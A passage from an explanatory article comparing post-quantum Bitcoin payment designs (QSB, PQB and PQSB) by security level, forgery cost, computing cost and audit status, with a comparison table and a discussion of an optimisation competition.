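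Cryptographers would normally consider 88 bits too low, but forgery is much harder in about ten minutes than over years. To make 2⁸⁸ attempts in ten minutes, a thief would need about 5 × 10²³ attempts per second. Bitcoin's miners together make roughly 10²¹ hashes per second, about one five-hundredth of that, and their specialised chips couldn't simply be switched to this task. Grover's algorithm would reduce the number of steps, but they have to run one after another, and ten minutes leaves little time for them.

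The protection weakens if a payment gets stuck. A payment with a low fee can wait for days when the network is busy, and in the relayed version everybody can see it while it waits. Replacing it with a second payment from the same vault could reveal more of the one-time secrets, as in QSB, so an owner would be wise to offer a generous fee from the start. In the direct version, only the chosen miner sees the payment before the block appears. The relayed version has the lower security level and also gives strangers a chance to attack.

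Fisch and Bünz compare the cost of a forgery with what miners earn for the same amount of hashing, and conclude that it would exceed all the bitcoin that will ever exist. They call this "an estimate of scale, not a proof." The conclusion holds comfortably for 124 bits but doesn't seem to hold for 88. Miners make 2⁸⁸ hashes in about three and a half days and receive roughly 1,600 new bitcoin for them, while Bitcoin's total supply will be about 21 million. A forging attempt may take more work than a mining hash, but it would have to take thousands of times more for a forgery to cost more than the total supply.

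As of 7 December, Stone had found no published review of PQSB by an outside expert. Nobody has audited the code, and the demonstration program stores the owner's secrets in plain text, where anyone with access to the computer could read them. Espresso warns users not to trust it with coins they cannot afford to lose. The company has a commercial interest in the design because it is building "Bunker Mode" accounts for wallets and for custodians, the firms that hold coins for others.

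### The designs side by side

The table gives security levels against a thief with an ordinary computer or, for QSB, one who can also run Shor's algorithm. "Direct" means the payer has to take the transaction to a willing miner.

| | QSB in August | QSB with improved code | PQB | PQSB, direct version | PQSB, relayed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | About 3,100 GPU-hours, $320 | Under $67, or about 640 GPU-hours at the August price | 8 GPU-hours, about $3 (estimate) | 17 seconds (average of five runs) | 147 seconds (one live test) |
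| Hardware | Roughly 100 GPUs | RTX 4090 in the benchmark | One RTX 4090 | M3 MacBook Pro | RTX 5090 |
| Price per GPU-hour | 10.3 cents | 10.3 cents (assumed) | 37.5 cents | Owner's laptop | None given |
| Security level | About 118 bits | About 118 bits | 128 bits | 124 bits before confirmation | 88 bits before confirmation (target) |
| Route to a miner | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Ordinary network |
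| Tested on | Live network | Benchmark only | Unclear | Local test network | Live network |
| Audit | None reported | None reported | Unaudited | Unaudited | Unaudited |

The computing row mixes one completed QSB payment, a figure calculated from benchmark results, an estimate by PQB's developers and two short sets of timings. An RTX 5090 also does much more work per second than a laptop. The differences between QSB and the December designs are too large for these problems to reverse their order. The order of PQB and the relayed version of PQSB is less meaningful, because PQB's eight hours provide a much higher security level.

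### Faster code and a different design

According to StarkWare's figures, the competition made QSB about five times cheaper in a week. According to Fireblocks' figures, changing the design made the payment about a further twenty times cheaper, if the $59 refers to the improved code. Even on the lowest reading, the design change cut the cost about eightfold, which is more than the competition did.

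QSB's three searches need about 211 trillion attempts on average, no matter how fast the code runs. To finish them in eight hours on one RTX 4090, a program would have to check 7.3 billion candidates per second, about eight times the best speed implied by the benchmark. A new design can reduce the work by using an easier puzzle, or one whose attempts each take less computation, and make up the lost security elsewhere.

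Some of PQB's advantage may come from good programming. Its eight-hour figure depends on how efficient Yomtov's code is, and nobody has published a comparison in which equally skilled programmers optimised both designs. A competition for PQB might also make it faster. A fivefold gain would cut the computing cost to about 60 cents, but the payer would save only $2.40 and still owe the mining fees.

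The QSB competition could not have accepted PQB as an entry. It scored programs on how quickly they carried out two fixed tasks, so entrants could not submit a way to avoid most of the work. ECDSA.Fail gave entrants more freedom, since they could rebuild the circuit as long as it computed the right answer. The QSB organisers had a good reason to be stricter. A computer can measure a program's speed in seconds, but a new payment design needs a new argument that thieves can't defeat it, and experts have to check that argument.

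The main advantage of the improved QSB code over the December designs is that it runs the same searches as before, so any confidence people had in Levy's security argument still applies. PQB and PQSB have had only days of public scrutiny, and a mistake in either could cost an owner far more than the $60 or so saved on computing.

It is unclear whether AI contributed to the two designs. Neither CoinLab nor Stone reports that Fireblocks or Espresso used AI agents or reused code from the competition. Fireblocks' comparison with a $59 QSB payment suggests that Yomtov knew roughly how far the cost had fallen, but it isn't evidence that the competition's programs helped make PQB cheaper.
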